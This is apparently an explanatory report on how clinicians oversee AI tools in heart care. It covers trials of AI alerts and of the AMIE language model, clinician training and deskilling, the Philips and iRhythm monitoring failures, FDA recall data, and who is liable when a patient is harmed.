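The trial had little chance of finding a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The dispatchers also worked with and without alerts during the same period, so they may have learned from the alerts and recognised more arrests without them.

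Dispatchers had good reason to be wary of the software, because only 17.8% of its alerts were correct. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. That would have raised the number of such dispatches by 2.7%, which might be worthwhile for a condition that kills within minutes. But a dispatcher who had just seen four false alarms would find it hard to treat the fifth alert as an emergency.

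The alert also came without an explanation, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, though an explanation might not have helped much. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that clinicians find explanations of AI-ECG results somewhat helpful and reassuring but seldom change a patient's care because of them. Reassurance is useful only if the result is right. A dispatcher might benefit more from a prompt to ask whether the patient is breathing normally, because the answer would help show whether the alert was correct.

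There is still little evidence on using AI to recognise cardiac arrest and start the emergency response. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review, included only three studies on this use.

### Language models and complicated cases

The most encouraging result in heart care comes from a trial of a language model, which can discuss a case in addition to giving an answer. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 patients at a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, a Google system, and one without. Both could see the test reports and the original scans and tracings.

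AMIE read the written reports, drafted an assessment and answered the cardiologist's questions. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which one had used AI. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE (14 cases) and 24.3% of those made without it (26 cases). Important information was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of those made without it. The specialists preferred the AI-assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties.

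The cardiologists reported a probably significant hallucination (a false statement made up by the model) in 6.5% of cases. In one, AMIE described abnormal ridges of muscle in the left ventricle that the scan report did not mention, but it corrected itself when the cardiologist questioned the claim. AMIE also confused measurements taken during exercise with those taken at rest, and recommended tests the patient had already had.

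O'Sullivan and colleagues are reassured that the cardiologists spotted these errors and still produced better assessments overall. But the 6.5% counts only the hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed. A false statement that a cardiologist believed and copied into the assessment would be missing from that figure, though the specialists might have caught it as an error. Unlike the Brno experiment, the trial did not plant known mistakes, so it cannot show what share of AMIE's errors the cardiologists caught.

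The conditions also favoured the cardiologists, who had the original test results in front of them and could check any claim that looked odd. They were not seeing patients at the same time, and no one's treatment depended on their answers. Many of the researchers worked for Google, and the specialists who judged the assessments came from the clinic where the team had developed AMIE's instructions. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. A newer one might make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

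The main comparison also left out AMIE working alone, so it is unclear whether the cardiologists using it did better or worse than it would have done alone. A general medicine trial described by Sánchez raises the possibility that they did worse. In that trial, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. No one measured how often the doctors saw the right answer and rejected it.

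## What training do clinicians need in order to intervene?

Clinicians need to know how to operate a particular AI tool, how it goes wrong, and what to do when it does. Research in heart care has mostly covered operation. Nurses and students have learned to record usable heart images with AI guidance after short courses, but no published trial appears to have tested whether heart clinicians can spot an AI tool's mistakes after being trained to do so.

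Clinicians need training that suits the tool and the decision each of them makes, so a general warning to be sceptical of AI would not be enough.

### What each role needs to know

| Role | Decisions | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sonographer | Is the view good enough to measure? Should this measurement stand, or does it need redrawing or a new scan? | How poor views, shadows and irregular heartbeats distort results; which measurements this software often gets wrong |
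| Nurse or technician | Is the recording clean enough? Should I repeat it before the patient leaves? | Where the electrodes or probe should go; which patients the tool is meant for; what its error messages mean |
| Primary care doctor | Does this patient need another test after an alert, or despite a negative result? | How likely the disease was before the test; how often alerts are right in similar patients |
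| Cardiologist | Do the images, the measurements and the patient's condition fit together? Should I follow the AI or override it? | The kinds of case in which the software does better or worse than cardiologists |
| Person who monitors the tool | Does it still work in this hospital? Should we pause it? | Software versions, local error and override rates, and how much these vary by chance |

Much of the sonographer's knowledge applies to only one product. In the Tokyo trial, the software was weakest at measuring the width of the left ventricle at its emptiest. A sonographer who knew this could check that width every time and look at the other measurements more quickly.

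Nurses and technicians can repeat a bad ECG recording in a few minutes if the electrodes are still on, but if the patient has gone home, it means another appointment. The quality checks in Anumana's ECG software rejected about one recording in eight in its validation study. Software can also accept a recording that it should have rejected. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a guide for sonographers, warns that a poor or wrongly labelled view can produce a confident but wrong result.

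Primary care doctors have to combine an alert with what they already know about the patient. If 20 out of 100 breathless patients aged about 70 have a low ejection fraction, software with the sensitivity and specificity in Anumana's study would flag 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag 13 of the other 80. More than half of the flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in ten in the earlier example, where only 2% of people at the clinic had the condition. Three of the 70 unflagged patients would also have a low ejection fraction. A doctor who has learned only that most alerts are false could therefore make the wrong decision about a breathless patient.

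Cardiologists already know the diseases, so their training can focus on how their judgement compares with the software's. For example, the aortic stenosis study described earlier gives a cardiologist reason to recheck the measurements before overruling a flag in a low-gradient patient, and to expect some false alarms in moderate disease.

The person who monitors the tool needs to know some statistics. Suppose that cardiologists usually correct 17% of the software's ejection fractions, about the rate in the Cedars-Sinai trial, and that one month they correct 25 out of 100. The increase could reflect a fault in the software, but if the department reviews 100 a month, chance alone would produce at least one month that bad in about one year out of four. That person should look at the corrected cases before deciding whether the software is at fault.

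Some events call for a reassessment regardless of the figures. Elnaeem's list includes a major software update, new ultrasound equipment, a different group of patients, a cluster of implausible results and a safety notice from the manufacturer or a regulator. Sonographers will often notice these changes first, so they need to know whom to tell. A useful fault report gives the tool and its version, the AI's output, the sonographer's own finding, and what the sonographer did and why. According to *Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology* (Lucki, Lucka and colleagues, 2026), European associations for cardiac imaging and nuclear medicine also stress continuous monitoring of AI tools.

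### Checking an automated ejection fraction

Suppose the 70-year-old woman has her echocardiogram and the software reports an ejection fraction of 46%, which is mildly reduced. The figures in this example are invented, but the errors are common.

Before looking at the software's ejection fraction of 46%, the sonographer watches the heart beating on the screen and makes a rough estimate, which is lower. This order reduces the risk of anchoring on the software's answer.

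The sonographer then checks that the ultrasound beam passes through the tip of the left ventricle and along its full length. If the probe is slightly out of place, the beam cuts through at a slant and the chamber looks shorter than it is. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* (Tupu, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) describes this foreshortening as an important source of error in volumes and ejection fractions. Even a perfect outline of a foreshortened chamber gives wrong measurements. Some software rejects such views automatically, but the sonographer should still compare the chamber's length in the two standard views and scan again if one is clearly shorter. In this case the view is good.

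The sonographer next checks the contour. The software has measured the ventricle at 120 millilitres when it is fullest and 65 when it is emptiest. In the second image, the software's outline cuts across the chamber and leaves out an area near the tip. When the sonographer redraws the line along the wall, the volume rises from 65 to 80 millilitres and the ejection fraction falls to 33% (40 ÷ 120).

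The choice of heartbeat also matters. The woman has atrial fibrillation, so her heartbeats vary in length. The software picked one that followed a long pause, which gave the ventricle extra time to fill and made it pump more strongly than usual. The sonographer measures five beats, gets 33%, 26%, 31%, 24% and 31%, and uses the average, 29%.

The last check is whether the result fits the clinical picture. An ejection fraction of 29% fits with breathlessness. If the woman had felt well, or if an echo a month earlier had shown 60%, the sonographer would have good reason to measure again. A smaller difference, such as a fall from 55% to 50%, may reflect only a change of reader. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), the British Society of Echocardiography's position statement, cites variation of up to ±14% between observers. A leaking mitral valve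 can also make the ejection fraction look normal when the muscle is weak, because the ventricle empties easily when some of the blood flows backwards.

Here the sonographer corrects the ejection fraction from 46% to 29%, which is below the 35% threshold for considering a defibrillator. If the view, contour, heartbeats and clinical picture had all supported 46%, the sonographer would have accepted it. If the images had been too poor to show the walls, the sonographer should have rejected the number. They could then have repeated the scan with a contrast agent, which makes the edge of the chamber easier to see, or reported that the ejection fraction could not be measured.

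If the sonographer and the software still disagree after these checks, Elnaeem recommends recording the sonographer's finding as the main result, noting the AI's answer as a discrepancy and telling the cardiologist before the report is final. This rule guards against automation bias, but it puts the sonographer's finding first even when the software is right, and the ECG readers in Siena lost accuracy by trusting themselves too much. Telling the cardiologist is therefore the most valuable step. Elnaeem proposed these rules alone, and practising sonographers have not yet tested them.

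A check this thorough takes minutes, so sonographers can't do it for every measurement in an AI-assisted echo. Training also has to cover which measurements to prioritize, such as an ejection fraction that is close to a treatment threshold or has changed sharply since the last echo.

### Scanning with AI guidance

There is much better evidence that beginners can learn to record an echo with AI guidance. In the best-known study, from 2021, Narang and colleagues gave a short course to eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. The nurses then scanned 240 adults at two US hospitals, using software that gave directions for moving the probe and saved each clip when the picture was good enough.

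Expert readers judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle and to check for fluid around the heart, and 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle. Results for some other structures were worse. Only 57.5% of the scans were good enough to assess the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that carries blood from the lower body to the heart.

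Elnaeem points out that the experts judged whether the images were adequate to answer a few simple questions, not whether anyone reached the right diagnosis. The scan was also shorter than a full echo, and the study's purpose was to support FDA authorisation of the software. The study shows that nurses can take useful pictures with the software's help, but not that they would recognise an unusual heart or a misleading image.

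A later trial gives some idea of how much the nurses depended on the software. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost and colleagues (2025) had an expert and an AI-guided novice scan each of 240 patients. Five cardiologists assessed the scans without knowing who had recorded them. When the software rated a view as good and recorded it automatically, 99.7% of the clips were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% when the novice recorded manually. The manual clips may have come from the patients who were hardest to scan, so the gap may exaggerate the difference in judgement between the novice and the software. But the result suggests that a novice should call someone more experienced when the software doesn't record a view automatically.

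*AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients* describes a study in which novices' training included a two-hour session and an hour of hands-on practice. An expert stepped in if they could not get usable views within five minutes. Shittu and Quaye's (2025) review of nine studies, *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators*, reports that the novices got usable views in about 96% of 80 scans.

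Good images did not guarantee a correct result. In a separate group of patients in the same study, the software detected only 56% to 70% of those with an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, so it missed at least three in ten. Someone who has learned only to follow the on-screen instructions might treat a normal result as conclusive, especially if the software has rated the view as good.

Beginners also find it difficult to measure blood flow. Doppler ultrasound is accurate only when the beam points along the stream of blood, and a badly angled beam makes the flow look slower than it is. Shittu and Quaye describe a study of 50 children in Uganda in which health workers used AI guidance to look for valve damage. More than 90% of the scans were adequate for assessing leaks in the mitral valve, but only about 50% were adequate for aortic stenosis. A clinic could not rely on the results for ejection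 fraction to judge whether nurses can scan for aortic stenosis.

Two small randomised trials tested AI guidance as a teaching aid:

| | Learners | With AI | Standard training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Karni and colleagues (2025): success in recording one standard view | 48 medical students | 88% | 76% |
| Baum and colleagues (2023): median time to record the same view | 43 hospital doctors in training | 57 seconds | 85 seconds |
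| Baum and colleagues (2023): correct recognition of a weakly pumping heart | 43 hospital doctors in training | 85% | 50% |

The students took 53 seconds longer to complete the whole examination with AI, perhaps because they were following its instructions closely. The results are promising, but Shittu and Quaye's account of them does not show how well the students would scan once the AI was switched off. *Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Ultrasound* (Ferre, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that AI teaching tools improve competence as limited. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, another review, notes that most studies used short training and asked experts to judge the images.

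### Learning to detect errors

Learning to operate a tool is different from learning to catch its mistakes. The TRICORDER training, for example, covered pairing the stethoscope with a phone and fixing a poor signal. A GP could do both perfectly and still not know how to interpret a flagged result.

Elnaeem found no experiment that exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scanned a patient. The Brno experiment planted errors on ECGs, but it did not test a way of teaching doctors to catch them.

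The closest test of training comes from outside heart care. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled when a language model gave them wrong advice. AI literacy usually means a general understanding of how AI systems work and where they fail. The trial shows that a course on AI is not enough to make someone a reliable checker. It included only physicians with this training, so it can't show whether others would have done worse.

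One reason may be that general courses give little practice with the task itself. Someone who knows that a model sometimes invents facts still needs knowledge of echo to notice that an ejection fraction came from a foreshortened view. The American Society of Echocardiography's first guideline on ultrasound artefacts (false image features created by the scanning process) may therefore be as useful to someone checking AI as a lesson on machine learning. According to AuntMinnie's *ASE publishes first guideline on cardiac ultrasound artifacts*, the guideline explains what common artefacts look like, how they arise and how to avoid them.

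### How much training clinicians have had

Most heart clinicians who use AI have had no formal training in it. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* reports a survey, conducted between December 2024 and March 2025, of 756 professionals, more than half of them cardiologists. About 63% used AI at least occasionally, but only 7.8% had formal training. Even if everyone with training used AI, about seven in eight users had no training.

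In the survey, people with training had about three times the odds of higher AI use. Training may have encouraged them to use AI, or enthusiasts may have been more likely to take a course. Either way, greater use is a poor measure of whether oversight training works, because such training should sometimes lead people to use a tool less. The share of cardiologists with high confidence in AI for treatment decisions rose from 64% to 84% if the AI provided explanations, but the survey did not test whether that confidence was justified.

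Ferre and colleagues found similar gaps in an international survey of 1,154 health professionals about bedside ultrasound. Clinicians felt inadequately trained in AI-assisted ultrasound, and almost half said they would verify every AI finding before making a decision. This is sensible, but few busy clinicians would have time to do it, and doing it properly takes the skills that many of them said they lacked.

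Future cardiologists may not be much better prepared. *Machine learning in cardiology education* (2026) argues that training programmes have hardly changed and that many trainees finish with too little knowledge of the technology. *Embracing Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Disease Fellowship* (Derector and Ricketti, 2025) calls for AI education in US cardiology fellowships, the specialist training that follows general medicine.

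### What heart societies recommend

Heart societies have started to name the skills that clinicians need, but their recent documents give little detail on how to teach or test them. A US statement on advanced heart imaging, published in late 2025 with the support of 25 professional societies, sets milestones, minimum numbers of procedures and ways to assess competence for echo, CT, MRI and nuclear scans. The American College of Cardiology's *The Imager of the Future* (2026) says that imaging specialists must be able to validate AI results by reviewing the original images. Ron Blankstein, vice chair of the committee that wrote the 2025 statement, also stressed the need to judge whether an AI output is valid.

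Neither that article nor ACC's *New Training Statement Outlines Core Competencies, Training Requirements For Advanced CV Imaging* (2025), which does not mention AI, gives a number of training hours or practice cases for AI. The numbers of procedures still matter for oversight, because a cardiologist who has read many echoes is better able to spot a wrong contour. However, a trainee who reads all of them with AI measurements already displayed may learn less from each one, so programmes should record how many the trainee read without AI.

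The British Society of Echocardiography's statement, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, is more explicit about AI. It names three areas of competence: a basic understanding of AI and how to assess its reliability, skill in handling data, and an understanding of ethics and law. The society plans webinars, online courses and practical workshops, but has not set required training hours or a pass mark. The list also does not fit a working sonographer's job well, because sonographers will rarely need to clean a dataset but will need to reject a bad contour several times a week.

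Other societies have offered even less detail. The American Society of Echocardiography's *Artificial Intelligence Fact Sheet 1* (2025) says that AI does not remove the need for a clinician's interpretation and expertise. ACC's *Empowering the AI-Enabled Clinician* describes a resource centre, tools for choosing AI products and a planned guide to writing prompts, all optional. *Training the cardiologist of 2035*, a talk at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026, argued for a new cardiology curriculum.

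*AI Competency*, a paper on medical education in general, describes four steps in developing a competency: listing it, designing the training, choosing an assessment and setting a pass level. Most work on AI has focused on listing competencies, and the heart societies are mostly at that stage too. Radiology has more experience with AI training. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* says that users must learn when to accept, question, verify or reject an output, but that even in this field few programmes assess this objectively.

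Until a professional society sets a standard, a hospital must write its own. It could require each sonographer to check a set of stored echoes, some with faulty AI measurements, before using the software on patients. No evidence shows what the pass mark should be, so the hospital could base its first one on the scores of its own experienced staff.

### Deskilling

Deskilling can happen when an experienced clinician loses a skill through lack of practice, or when a trainee never acquires it because the software has always done the job. Either would weaken oversight, because a sonographer needs much the same skill to check a contour as to draw one.

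The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. After they had been using AI routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without it, a relative fall of about a fifth.

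Sánchez treats this result as a reason for further research, not as proof of deskilling. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. The study also can't show whether the doctors would have regained their skill with practice. AI does help while it is running. In a randomised trial Sánchez describes, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that always had AI available might therefore accept some loss of unaided skill.

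No one has shown the same effect in heart care. Elnaeem found no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers. Bennett and colleagues warn that AI may already be affecting how clinicians behave, but the evidence they cite is the colonoscopy study. The ECG evidence is no clearer. Declining skill may also explain the fall in edits at Cedars-Sinai, but the figures can't separate it from the other possible reasons.

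The risk of losing skills probably varies by task. A doctor who uses AI-ECG to look for a low ejection fraction has little unaided skill to lose, but a sonographer who stops tracing ventricles could lose a skill that the hospital will need when the software fails. The British society consulted groups of people with experience of heart disease, who wanted staff to stay competent in case the AI was wrong or unavailable.

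A hospital could test whether AI echo software weakens sonographers' manual skills. Before installing the software, it would ask sonographers to measure a set of stored echoes by hand, then repeat the test with similar echoes after six and twelve months of use. Sonographers who had not yet received the software would take the same tests. If only the AI users got worse, deskilling would be a likely explanation.

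### Unaided practice, reading first and planted errors

Regular practice without AI is the most obvious protection against deskilling. Elnaeem recommends that trainees learn to scan and measure by hand before using AI, and that qualified sonographers keep practising without it and have their unaided skills assessed. Beginners would then lose some of the help that AI guidance provided in the teaching trials. One compromise is to let them use the guidance early on but require them to pass a test without it.

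If qualified sonographers measured one ejection fraction in 20 by hand, they would give up just under two of the 36 hours that AI saves them per 1,000 echoes, by the earlier estimate. A sonographer who did 15 echoes a day would then measure three or four a week by hand. Nobody has tested whether that is enough to maintain the skill.

Another proposal is for clinicians to reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. This keeps them practising and protects them from anchoring on the machine's number. But people can become attached to a wrong first answer, as in the Siena study. Reading first would probably work better if clinicians then had to explain any disagreement or ask a colleague to settle it. Reading first also takes up much of the time AI was supposed to save, so it may be better kept for training sessions and high-stakes cases than used on every echo.

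Test cases with planted errors come closest to measuring the skills a checker needs. Elnaeem suggests using simulation to expose sonographers safely to wrong AI advice. For echo, a teacher could take stored studies and shift a contour, select an unusual heartbeat or mislabel a view. Sonographers would then accept, correct or reject each result and find out straight away whether they were right. Using stored studies keeps planted errors out of real patients' records.

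Most of the AI outputs in such a test should be correct, unlike those in the Brno experiment. Otherwise people may score well by rejecting almost everything. The test should therefore report the share of wrong outputs each person caught and the share of correct ones they rejected.

The test also needs a fair number of errors. If a sonographer catches 14 out of 20, the score is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 86%. With 35 out of 50, the score is the same but the range narrows to about 56% to 81%. A short test can show which kinds of error a sonographer misses, but it is too imprecise to certify them as a safe checker. A department could combine everyone's results to find the errors most staff miss, then teach those first.

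## What has happened when human review failed?

In two well-documented US cases, human review failed because abnormal heart rhythms never reached the people who were supposed to check them. Over two years, a Philips monitoring service did not send some recordings to its technicians, and a patch made by iRhythm stopped sending recordings once it reached a limit. The FDA learned of patient deaths in both cases, although no one can be sure a prompt warning would have saved them.

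### How the Philips service lost recordings

Suppose the 70-year-old woman's doctor suspects she has atrial fibrillation that comes and goes. The doctor could prescribe Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry, a Philips service that monitors patients at home. Innolitics' *Braemar Telemetry Patch System* describes how it works. The patient wears a patch that records her heartbeat and sends the signal to a handheld monitor. An algorithm on the monitor looks for abnormal rhythms, and the monitor sends recordings over the mobile phone network to technicians, who review them. In its patient guide, Philips says trained technicians watch for unusual activity 24 hours a day and may contact the doctor.

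The monitoring centre uses software called the Monitoring Service Application to process incoming recordings. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) reports that one step in the software, called Secondary Analysis, was off. As a result, the software failed to send some of the recordings that arrived between July 2022 and July 2024 to a technician.

Some of these recordings met the criteria for notifying the doctor, but no notification went out. According to the FDA safety notice *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, they included rhythms that an algorithm had already identified. These rhythms included atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat, ventricular tachycardia (a fast and sometimes deadly rhythm from the lower chambers) and heart block, in which signals from the upper chambers reach the lower ones late or not at all.

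If the missing recordings had included the woman's atrial fibrillation, her doctor might have received a reassuring report and decided against a blood thinner. The doctor would have had little reason to suspect that any recordings were missing.

Philips (2025) said it had found the fault itself and described it as a "software configuration issue". The company wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended. According to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025), the FDA announced the correction on 13 January 2025 and classified it as the most serious type of recall.

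### Injuries, deaths and the cause of the fault

By then the FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths. The recall record also lists 41,282 customers and a quantity in commerce of about 130,000. That quantity is probably the number of patients or prescriptions. It cannot be the number of software copies, because the same entry lists only one copy in use.

A report of an injury does not prove that the fault caused it. A blood thinner might have prevented a stroke in a patient with undetected atrial fibrillation, for example, but some patients have strokes despite taking one. The true number of injuries could also be higher than 109. The FDA published that figure less than four weeks after Philips wrote to customers, when many practices had probably not yet looked for missing events.

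The FDA recorded the cause as "use error", which it can revise until it closes the recall. The error was probably Philips's, since its own technicians worked at the monitoring centre, though the phrase may suggest that a doctor or nurse misused the monitor. If such an important step can stay off for so long, the software's design and the company's checks are partly to blame too.

It is unclear whether the fault involved machine learning. According to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, the patient's monitor uses the same algorithm as an older model, whose file number shows that its application was filed in 2009. Innolitics found no sign of machine learning in the summary for another older monitor that worked with the Monitoring Service Application. The summary for a competing product, also on Innolitics, does describe deep neural networks.

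This makes it more likely that the monitor used a rule-based algorithm, but only the monitor. Secondary Analysis ran at the monitoring centre, and Philips and the FDA did not explain in their recall notices how it worked. The distinction matters little for human review, because the same fault could hide the results of either kind of algorithm.

### Who did the repair work

Philips offered to reprocess the old recordings, but medical practices had to do much of the work. According to the FDA, each practice had to log in to a website, acknowledge the letter, review a list of its affected patients, and choose whether Philips should reprocess the data for all, some or none of them. Philips then posted a report of any changes. The practice had to decide whether a change affected the patient's care and, if so, tell the patient, because Philips did not contact patients itself.

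The practice had to choose which patients to review before it knew whose missing events mattered, so reviewing everyone was the safest option, but it created the most work. If the 130,000 are patients, that is only about three per customer. At a guess, reading each patient's report, checking the record and contacting the patient if necessary would take 15 minutes, or 32,500 hours for all of them across the country.

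Philips put newly found urgent events in the report instead of sending them through the usual channels, and emailed the practice when the report was ready. An untreated patient with a dangerous rhythm therefore had to wait until someone opened it. Some of the recordings were more than two years old by then, so emergency calls about all of them would have made little sense. But a patient with heart block in 2022 might still need a pacemaker, and a separate warning would have made such cases harder to overlook.

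### The Zio AT monitor

iRhythm's Zio AT is a patch that records the heart for up to 14 days. Medical Device Network's *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning* describes the software that analyses the recordings as AI-powered. During those days, the system sends abnormal rhythms to a monitoring centre, which can notify the doctor. A report on the whole recording follows at the end.

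FDA inspectors visited iRhythm Technologies in the summer of 2022, and the agency then sent the company a warning letter (FDA, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc*, 2023). The company's device could send no more than 100 patient-triggered events and 500 software-detected events for review.

A limit of 500 detected events allows about 36 a day over 14 days. A patient with 100 events a day would reach it on the fifth day and have no automatic alerts for the remaining nine. The patients with the most frequent abnormal rhythms were therefore the most likely to lose these alerts.

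According to the FDA inspectors, iRhythm had received 28 complaints by August 2022 about serious episodes that the limit had kept from doctors while the patient was wearing the patch. In one case, a doctor had asked to be notified immediately of dangerous rhythms but did not learn of the patient's fatal rhythm until eight days later. Another patient had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the report came a week later.

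Doctors could not plan around the limit because the instructions did not mention it. A small alert appeared on the report when the device was close to the limit, but with no explanation of what it meant or what to do. The equipment gave patients no signal when it stopped sending detected events. According to their manual, it also did not flash or make a noise when it was working normally.

The inspectors also found recordings stuck in iRhythm's system because patients' registrations were incomplete. Some registrations lacked only billing or insurance details. The FDA found that iRhythm had known about this problem since 2017. The company replied that Medicare billing rules required the registration information, but the FDA did not accept that as a reason for leaving the recordings unread.

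iRhythm also argued that the transmission limit was a feature of the design and not a fault. The FDA answered that devices should have reached the limit only rarely, and that complaints showed it happening more often than expected. The agency had cleared the monitor for patients who did not need real-time monitoring, while the company marketed it for high-risk patients. A week's delay is far more dangerous for them.

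iRhythm's recall updated the instructions to explain both problems. The FDA put it in Class II, a less serious class than the Philips recall received, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0183-2023*. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the monitor stayed on the market and that the FDA cleared changes to its design and labelling in late 2024. iRhythm expanded its regulatory and quality staff from 20 people to more than 100 in two years.

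The two companies' recordings stopped at different points:

| | Philips | Zio AT, transmission limit | Zio AT, incomplete registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where recordings stopped | Monitoring centre | Patient's device | iRhythm's computer system |
| Why | An analysis step was off | The device had used up its allowance | Patient or billing details were missing |
| How the doctor could eventually see them | By asking Philips to reprocess the data | In the report at the end of monitoring | After someone completed the registration |

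### Why better-trained reviewers would not have helped

The experiments described earlier showed reviewers every case and measured how many errors they caught. In the Philips and iRhythm cases, no reviewer could have caught the events because they were not on the screen.

Suppose an algorithm detects serious heart rhythms in 1,000 patients, the software fails to forward 100 of those cases to technicians, and the technicians act correctly on 95% of the rest. They would catch 855 cases. Training them to catch every case they saw would raise the total to 900, but the other 100 patients would still get no warning.

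The loss would also be hard to detect with the usual quality measures. If a supervisor rechecked a sample of the technicians' work, the technicians would score 95% whether or not the software was losing recordings. To find the loss, someone would have to compare the number of events the algorithm detected with the number that reached a technician.

Training could have helped a little with the Zio AT. A doctor who knew about the limit could have watched for the alert and had the patch replaced, which iRhythm said it offered to do. But the company would first have had to tell doctors about the limit.

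### Recall and adverse event data

Recalls of AI devices for the heart appear to be uncommon. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024 had been recalled, including three of the 91 cardiovascular ones. With so few cases, the underlying recall rate for heart devices could plausibly be from under 1% to about 9%. The study period ended before the Philips recall.

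In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked at the FDA's recall data in November 2024. They found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, according to MedTech Dive, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were wrong diagnoses or measurements, followed by delay or loss of a function.

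In the analysis by Ren and colleagues, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But a study of how accurately an algorithm reads an ECG would probably not have exposed a disabled routing step or a patient's unfinished registration.

Reports of injuries and malfunctions often don't give earlier warning than recalls, though they should. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of these reports, along with safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports.

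The FDA warns against using its reports to estimate how often devices cause harm, because many events go unreported and the agency does not know how often people use each device (*About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*). Missing alerts are especially likely to go unreported, because a doctor has to notice that an alert is missing before reporting it. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, more than 95% of the reports come from manufacturers, and nearly a third arrive late.

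The reports that do arrive seldom show whether AI was responsible. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five products accounted for more than 98% of them, and the two with the most reports were a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional.

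One of the heart cases involved HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan. A patient received a negative result in 2019, later had serious chest pain, and needed urgent cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow traced the false negative to a mistake by one of its analysts, not to the software. The database nevertheless lists the case as an injury linked to an AI device.

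An AI's errors can also be impossible to recognise from a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that puts a patient's risk of a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the software may still be right, because one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. Only a comparison across many patients would show whether the estimates were too high, but the FDA's form covers a single event.

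Babic and colleagues also found two reports that the WAVE Clinical Platform, which monitors hospital patients' heart rates remotely, had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither patient suffered severe harm, so the database lists both reports as malfunctions, and a search for injuries or deaths would miss them.

A company may receive many complaints but report few of them to regulators. After an FDA inspection, iRhythm reviewed 999,328 complaints from about three and a half years and sent the agency 13 reports. The FDA then identified two more complaints that the company should have reported. In both, the monitor had reached its transmission limit before a serious abnormal rhythm occurred.

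## Who is liable when a patient is harmed?

In the United States, the doctor or hospital is more likely to have to pay than the company that made the AI. Courts have long handled claims against doctors, but many have refused to treat software as a product. Companies can also write contracts that leave the final decision to the clinic. In the European Union, new rules make it easier to sue the maker of any AI software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026.

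No court appears to have ruled on harm from modern AI-ECG or echo software. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases about older programs and from recent lawsuits over chatbots.

### What a patient has to prove

A patient, or the family of a patient who has died, can bring several kinds of claim at once:

| Claim | Against | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Clinician | The clinician owed the patient a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, and this caused the injury |
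| Vicarious liability | Hospital or other employer | An employee was negligent while doing the job |
| Direct negligence | Hospital | The hospital chose, installed, maintained or monitored the AI carelessly, and this caused the injury |
| Product liability | Maker | The product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and the defect caused the injury |

A doctor's duty to a patient is rarely in dispute, so most negligence claims depend on the standard of care and causation. AI complicates both. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) explains that the patient must show it was unreasonable for the doctor to follow the software, or to depart from it. Software often works better for some groups of patients than for others, and the doctor may have had no way of knowing that it was unreliable for this patient. There may also be no settled practice against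 which to judge the doctor. If half of competent cardiologists would order an echocardiogram after the software raised a particular flag and half would not, it is hard to call either choice negligent.

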